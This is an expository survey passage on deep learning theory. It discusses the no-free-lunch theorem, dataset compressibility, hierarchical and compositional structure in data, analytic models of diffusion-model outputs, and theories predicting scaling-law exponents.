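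These results suggest that the optimiser is useful, but they are weaker support for the theory. The guarantee behind the rule assumes that each batch is independent of everything the network has seen before, and Litman and Guo note that repeated passes through the data break this assumption. The division task has only about 2,300 training examples, so the network saw each of them many times. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) cites several other methods claimed to speed up grokking, including Grokfast, which amplifies slowly changing gradients, and the Muon optimiser. Since methods based on different ideas can shorten the delay, a shorter delay doesn't show which explanation of it is correct.

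Amir's paper independently examines the mathematics and extends the framework, but it also limits what one can conclude from the framework. A component that becomes visible on new data may make predictions better or worse, depending on how it relates to the target. The same training run can generalise to one source of new data and fail on another, so in general nobody can tell from the training dynamics alone whether or when a network will generalise. This doesn't contradict the leave-one-out estimate, which assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Because Amir's contribution is mathematical, another group still needs to replicate the fivefold acceleration, preferably with several random starts and a well-tuned baseline.

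## What the data contributes: scaling laws and the structure of natural tasks

If the same training run can generalise to new data from one source but not another, an explanation of generalisation must include some fact about the data. In the four-step argument for a basic theory, that fact is the second step, the claim that natural tasks have simple solutions.

### Why every learner needs favourable data

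The no-free-lunch theorems make some claim of this kind unavoidable. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, every learner is right on exactly half of the examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification tasks.

Suppose each input consists of three bits, so there are eight inputs and $2^8=256$ possible targets. A learner sees the correct answer for every input except 010 and 101, and each answer it sees equals the input's first bit. Four targets agree with these six answers, one for each way of answering the other two inputs. A learner that favours simple functions will copy the first bit here too, predicting 0 for 010 and 1 for 101. It gets both right for one of the four targets, one right for two of them, and neither right for the last. Averaged over the four targets, it gets one of the two right, and so does a learner that makes any other predictions.

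The average gives equal weight to the target that copies the first bit on every input and the target that copies it on all but the two unseen inputs, where it reverses it. With more inputs, almost all targets have no pattern. Fewer than one in a million bit strings of a given length can be compressed by 21 bits or more. The theorem therefore averages over targets that are almost all noise, and it doesn't determine how well a learner does on the tasks people actually have.

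### How simple real data are

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real datasets are very far from this average, and that neural networks share their preference for low complexity. Wilson is one of the co-authors. By "simple" they mean low Kolmogorov complexity. Any compressed file gives an upper limit on this, and a trained network can serve as the compressor. If the network gives the correct label a probability $p_i$ for example $i$, a standard code can store that label in about $\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}$ bits. Apart from small terms,

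$$\text{complexity of the labels} \;\le\; \text{bits to describe the network} + \sum_{i=1}^n \log_2\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a network that can be stored in 10,000 bits encodes the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels using an average of two bits per label. The total is 110,000 bits, which is 56,000 fewer than it takes to write the labels out. The chance that random labels would allow such a saving is below $2^{-55{,}000}$. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, and could reject the hypothesis that the labels were random with extremely high confidence.

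This is weaker than the argument needs. In the example, 100,000 of the 110,000 bits encode labels that the network doesn't predict with confidence. The labels are certainly not random, but a function that gets nearly all of them right might still need a very long description. Compression shows that natural tasks contain regularities, but not how much of each task those regularities cover.

To test whether the same preference helps on unrelated problems, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into small images in which each pixel held one feature. Convolutional networks designed for photographs learned to predict the labels well, although the images had no spatial pattern. The compression bounds came close to the measured test error, which the group takes as evidence that a general preference for simplicity explains nearly all of the networks' success.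 The bounds apply to networks compressed by the method of Lotfi and colleagues, so they have the limits described earlier.

The group also found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives exponentially lower probability to number sequences that need longer formulas. Even GPT-2 models with random weights favour short repeating patterns. But each case uses a different measure of simplicity: the size of the compressed file for the labels, the length of the arithmetic formula for the numbers, and the length of the repeating unit for the patterns. Each measure gives an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, but a task can be simple by one measure and complicated by another.

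People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to design a separate learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues answer that choosing a learner takes little data. Someone who picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples can be 99% confident that the chosen model's true error is within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples.

### Structure that makes a task learnable

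Low complexity alone doesn't determine how many examples a network needs. A table that covers ten values of each of 100 inputs has $10^{100}$ entries, and a learner that assumes only that the target is smooth needs a number of examples that also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Because of this curse of dimensionality, theorists have looked for more specific kinds of structure.

A power-law learning curve can arise from a power-law spectrum. With $n$ examples, a kernel method learns roughly its $n$ strongest modes. If the squared weight of the $k$th mode in the target is proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$, the unlearned part is roughly proportional to $n^{-s}$. With $s=0.5$, ten times as much data reduces the error to about 32% of its former value. Favero used this kind of analysis to show that infinitely wide convolutional networks can escape the curse of dimensionality when the target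 is local, meaning that it combines contributions from small neighbourhoods of the input. The difficulty then depends on the size of a neighbourhood, not the size of the whole image.

Another proposal is that natural data are hierarchical, as when letters form words and words form phrases. Matthieu Wyart's group, to which Favero belonged, built an artificial version called the random hierarchy model. Each class label expands into a pair of high-level features, each of those into a pair of lower-level ones, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives $d=2^L$ input symbols. Every feature has $m$ interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. In the group's experiments, deep networks learned to classify the inputs from about

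$$C\,m^L = C\,d^{\,\log_2 m}$$

examples, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, four synonyms and five levels, an input has 32 symbols and each class contains about $4.6\times10^{18}$ different inputs, but a deep network needs only about 10,000 examples. Doubling the length of the input adds one level, and so multiplies the number of examples by four.

The networks can do this because synonyms have the same correlation with the label. Once there are enough examples to distinguish these correlations from noise, a network can treat the synonyms as one feature, then do the same one level up. Shallow networks and kernel methods do not learn such data efficiently.

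The random hierarchy model is artificial, but it makes a prediction that can be tested on real data. When a diffusion model removes noise that was added to an image, the class of the restored image should change abruptly past a certain amount of noise, while low-level details change gradually. Favero reports experiments that confirm this transition for both images and language. This is good evidence that natural data have levels, but it doesn't show that they have few enough synonyms at each level for the sample-size formula to explain how well networks do on them.

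### A property that almost every task has

In a position paper, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue that any theory of deep learning must include compositional sparsity, an idea that co-author Tomaso Poggio of MIT had developed in earlier work. A function of $d$ inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on at most a small constant number of variables, and the number of these functions grows only polynomially with $d$. To approximate such a function to accuracy $\varepsilon$, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parameters, while a deep network whose connections match the composition needs on the order of $d\varepsilon^{-2}$. For 100 inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, that is $10^{100}$ parameters for the first network and 10,000 for the second, ignoring constants.

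The paper also proves that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of polynomial size whose gates each have only a few inputs. Because the property is so general, natural tasks very likely have it, but it is nearly useless for telling learnable tasks from unlearnable ones. Parity is compositionally sparse, since one can compute it by combining two bits at a time, but gradient descent usually fails to learn it when the relevant subset of bits is large. More generally, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can learn all circuits of polynomial size from examples. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, and say that compositional sparsity explains which functions a deep network can represent efficiently, not which ones it can learn.

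They point to extra structure that helps networks learn. In a staircase function such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, each term adds one variable to the term before it, so learning one term helps a network find the next. A network that has to learn the product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone gets no such help. Similarly, a network that is shown the running parity after each bit can learn the parity of twenty bits by learning only how to combine two bits, which has four cases. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that ordinary text contains many such intermediate steps, and that this may be why language models can learn to reason. They leave open which compositions networks can discover from data and whether SGD alone is enough to discover them.

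### Predicting a diffusion model's images

For one kind of network, theorists have gone from assumptions about structure to predictions of individual outputs. A diffusion model trains on images with added noise, then makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. For any finite set of training images $x_i$, theorists know exactly which function minimises the training loss. Given a noisy image $x$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it returns an average of the training images with weights proportional to

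$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

leaving out a rescaling of the images. Suppose the squared distances to two training images are 1.0 and 1.1. When $\sigma^2=1$ they get nearly equal weights, but when $\sigma^2=0.01$ the closer one gets about 150 times as much. As the noise falls, the nearest training image takes over completely. A diffusion model that reached the best possible training loss could therefore only reproduce its training images, so a model that makes new ones must be failing to reach it.

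Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, asked what the best function would be for a network with two limitations. Locality means that each output pixel can depend only on a small patch around it. Translation equivariance means that the network applies the same rule at every position. The solution has the same form as before, but works on patches. It compares each pixel's surroundings with every patch of every training image, and moves the pixel towards the central pixel of the patches that match best. The finished image is a mosaic of training patches. If the training set contains only an all-black and an all-white image and the patches are three pixels wide, the method can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

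They gave the same starting noise to this formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the resulting images pixel by pixel using $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. For residual networks on four sets of small images, the median $r^2$ was between 0.90 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages each pixel depends on a patch only a few pixels wide, so the number of legs in one part of the image can't affect what is drawn in another.

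This is a much more demanding test than predicting an average error, but it has limits. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size at each noise level in the trained network. For one type of network trained on faces, the match was better without equivariance, because eyes and mouths always appear in the same places. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median $r^2$ fell to about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises.

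Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that models learn this locality from the images, in which nearby pixels are strongly correlated, instead of getting it from their architecture. They found that transformers, which have no built-in locality, depend on nearby pixels in much the same way as convolutional networks. The best linear method for removing noise, the Wiener filter, keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of each principal direction, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the images along it and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. When $\sigma^2=0.1$, it keeps 91% of a direction with variance 1 and 9% of one with variance 0.01. For varied photographs, this makes each output pixel depend mainly on its neighbours, but for centred faces, a pixel near one eye also depends on the other eye.

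To test this, they added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a random colour each time, and trained a new convolutional network. Output pixels on the W now depended on the whole letter, including its distant parts. They also compared several formulas with a trained network:

| Method | $r^2$, CIFAR-10 | $r^2$, CelebA-HQ faces | $r^2$, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser (memorises) | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
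| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second network, different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Their own formula keeps the comparison with training images, but takes the relevant pixels from the Wiener filter and drops equivariance. It did best, and needs no measurements from a trained network. It still matches the network much less closely than a second network does, especially on MNIST. Kamb and Ganguli's formula also scored far lower here than in their own tests, so how well a formula matches must depend heavily on the network and the procedure.

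The W experiment shows that the data can determine which pixels a network uses, but that network could use the whole image. One of Kamb and Ganguli's networks could use only a 17 by 17 pixel area at each step, and no dataset could have made it use pixels outside that area. The data therefore determine what a network does only within the limits set by its architecture.

### What more data buys

Scaling laws measure the effect of data directly. A common formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, is

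$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on new text, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments.

When $\beta=0.185$, a value that comes up again below, and the model is so large that the middle term is negligible, ten times as much data multiplies the last term by $10^{-0.185}\approx0.65$. If $E=2$ and the last term starts at 1, the loss falls from 3 to 2.65, and another tenfold increase brings it to 2.43. Halving the last term takes about 42 times as much data.

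Scaling laws are part of the case for an emerging theory because such a regular curve over many orders of magnitude suggests a simple cause. But Simon and colleagues also list predicting these laws as an open problem, and for now engineers have to train models and fit the exponents to the results.

The slow improvement is also evidence about whether natural tasks are simple. If one short function fitted the data perfectly, the earlier bound for random fits would make the error fall in proportion to $1/n$. For a model that reads its data once, the excess loss summed over all tokens estimates how much it has had to learn. With $\beta=0.185$ this total grows as $D^{0.815}$, or about 6.5 times for each tenfold increase in data. Language therefore doesn't look like a task with one short solution that a network finds and then keeps. Either it has an almost endless supply of regularities, each less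 useful than the last, or networks are slow to find a short description that exists. In the first case, an Occam bound can still tighten because the description grows more slowly than the data, but natural tasks then have simple solutions only relative to the amount of data.

### Two explanations of the exponent

Some theorists derive the exponent from the dimension of the data. Although an image has thousands of pixels, realistic images may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. If $D$ examples cover a surface of dimension $k$, the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as $D^{-1/k}$. A model that fits a smooth target with small linear pieces makes an error proportional to the square of that distance, so its squared error falls as $D^{-4/k}$. An exponent of 0.185 would imply about 22 dimensions. If each piece uses a fixed number of parameters,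 the squared error falls at the same rate as parameters are added, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal.

One can test this account by trying to measure the dimension separately, but it assumes that the target is smooth on the surface. Danhofer and colleagues add that real data often depart from the ideal manifolds assumed in theory, and that it is unclear whether networks can efficiently learn the map from pixels to the surface.

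The rival account, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, divides a task into many separate skills or facts, called quanta. Suppose the $k$th most common one matters in a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and a model learns it after seeing it a fixed number of times. With $D$ examples the model learns about the first $D^{1/(1+a)}$ quanta, and the loss from the rest falls as $D^{-a/(1+a)}$. If each quantum takes a fixed number of parameters, the loss falls with model size as $N^{-a}$. This gives

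$$\alpha=a,\qquad \beta=\frac{a}{1+a},$$

so $\beta$ is always smaller than $\alpha$. With $a=0.227$, for example, $\beta$ is 0.185. The account also predicts that a smooth average curve can hide sudden gains on individual skills.

Theorists have proved versions of this for several simplified models, including one that has to learn many small parity tasks that occur with different frequencies. But *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since found power-law improvement on artificial data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't prove that the task has a power-law structure.

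### An exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text. Their theory predicts $\beta$ from two properties of the text, without fitting anything to the scaling curve. It assumes that more data helps mainly by letting a model use words further back in the text.

The derivation has three steps:

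1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-b}$. With $D$ training tokens, random variation in the measured correlations is about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can therefore detect dependence up to a distance of about $n^*=D^{1/(2b)}$.
2. The next token becomes easier to predict with more context. With $n$ earlier tokens, the best possible loss exceeds its final limit by an amount proportional to $n^{-g}$.
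3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its range, its excess loss is proportional to $(n^*)^{-g}$, which gives $\beta=g/(2b)$.

The group measured both exponents in TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | $b$ | $g$ | Predicted $\beta$ | Last term after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
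| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 65% |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 72% |

For TinyStories, ten times more data should extend the usable context by a factor of about 3.7. When the group trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of text, the loss curves were consistent with the predicted exponents over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data, and the curves for different lengths fell onto a single curve after the predicted rescaling. This is stronger evidence than a match between two slopes, which could be a coincidence.

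The prediction isn't entirely independent of training. Counting can't give reliable estimates of $g$ for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained language models. Different architectures gave consistent values, as did a method that only looks up matching passages, so $g$ seems to be a property of the text. The experiments reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at longer ones. The prediction uses the first, so the exponent might change at larger scale. The theory also doesn't predict the constant $B$ or the effect of model size.

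### Whether theory should turn to the data

Simon and colleagues say that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every training example. One commenter told Lawrence Chan that the missing complexity is probably in the data, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. If a language model generalises from its training text to a new task, the two must share some structure, but the commenter added that nobody can yet describe this structure well enough to make falsifiable claims. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory can derive that from the loss functions of the three tasks.

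Chan's reply that generalisation must also reflect the learner is compatible with the same theorem, under which learners are equal only on average over all tasks. The research on data supports him, since deep networks learn the random hierarchy model efficiently and kernel methods don't. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail for shallow networks too, because such networks would not learn quickly enough within the usable context. They also report that on some artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do, because convolutional networks can reuse at every position what they have learned at one. This difference comes from the architecture, so statistics of the text alone could not predict it.
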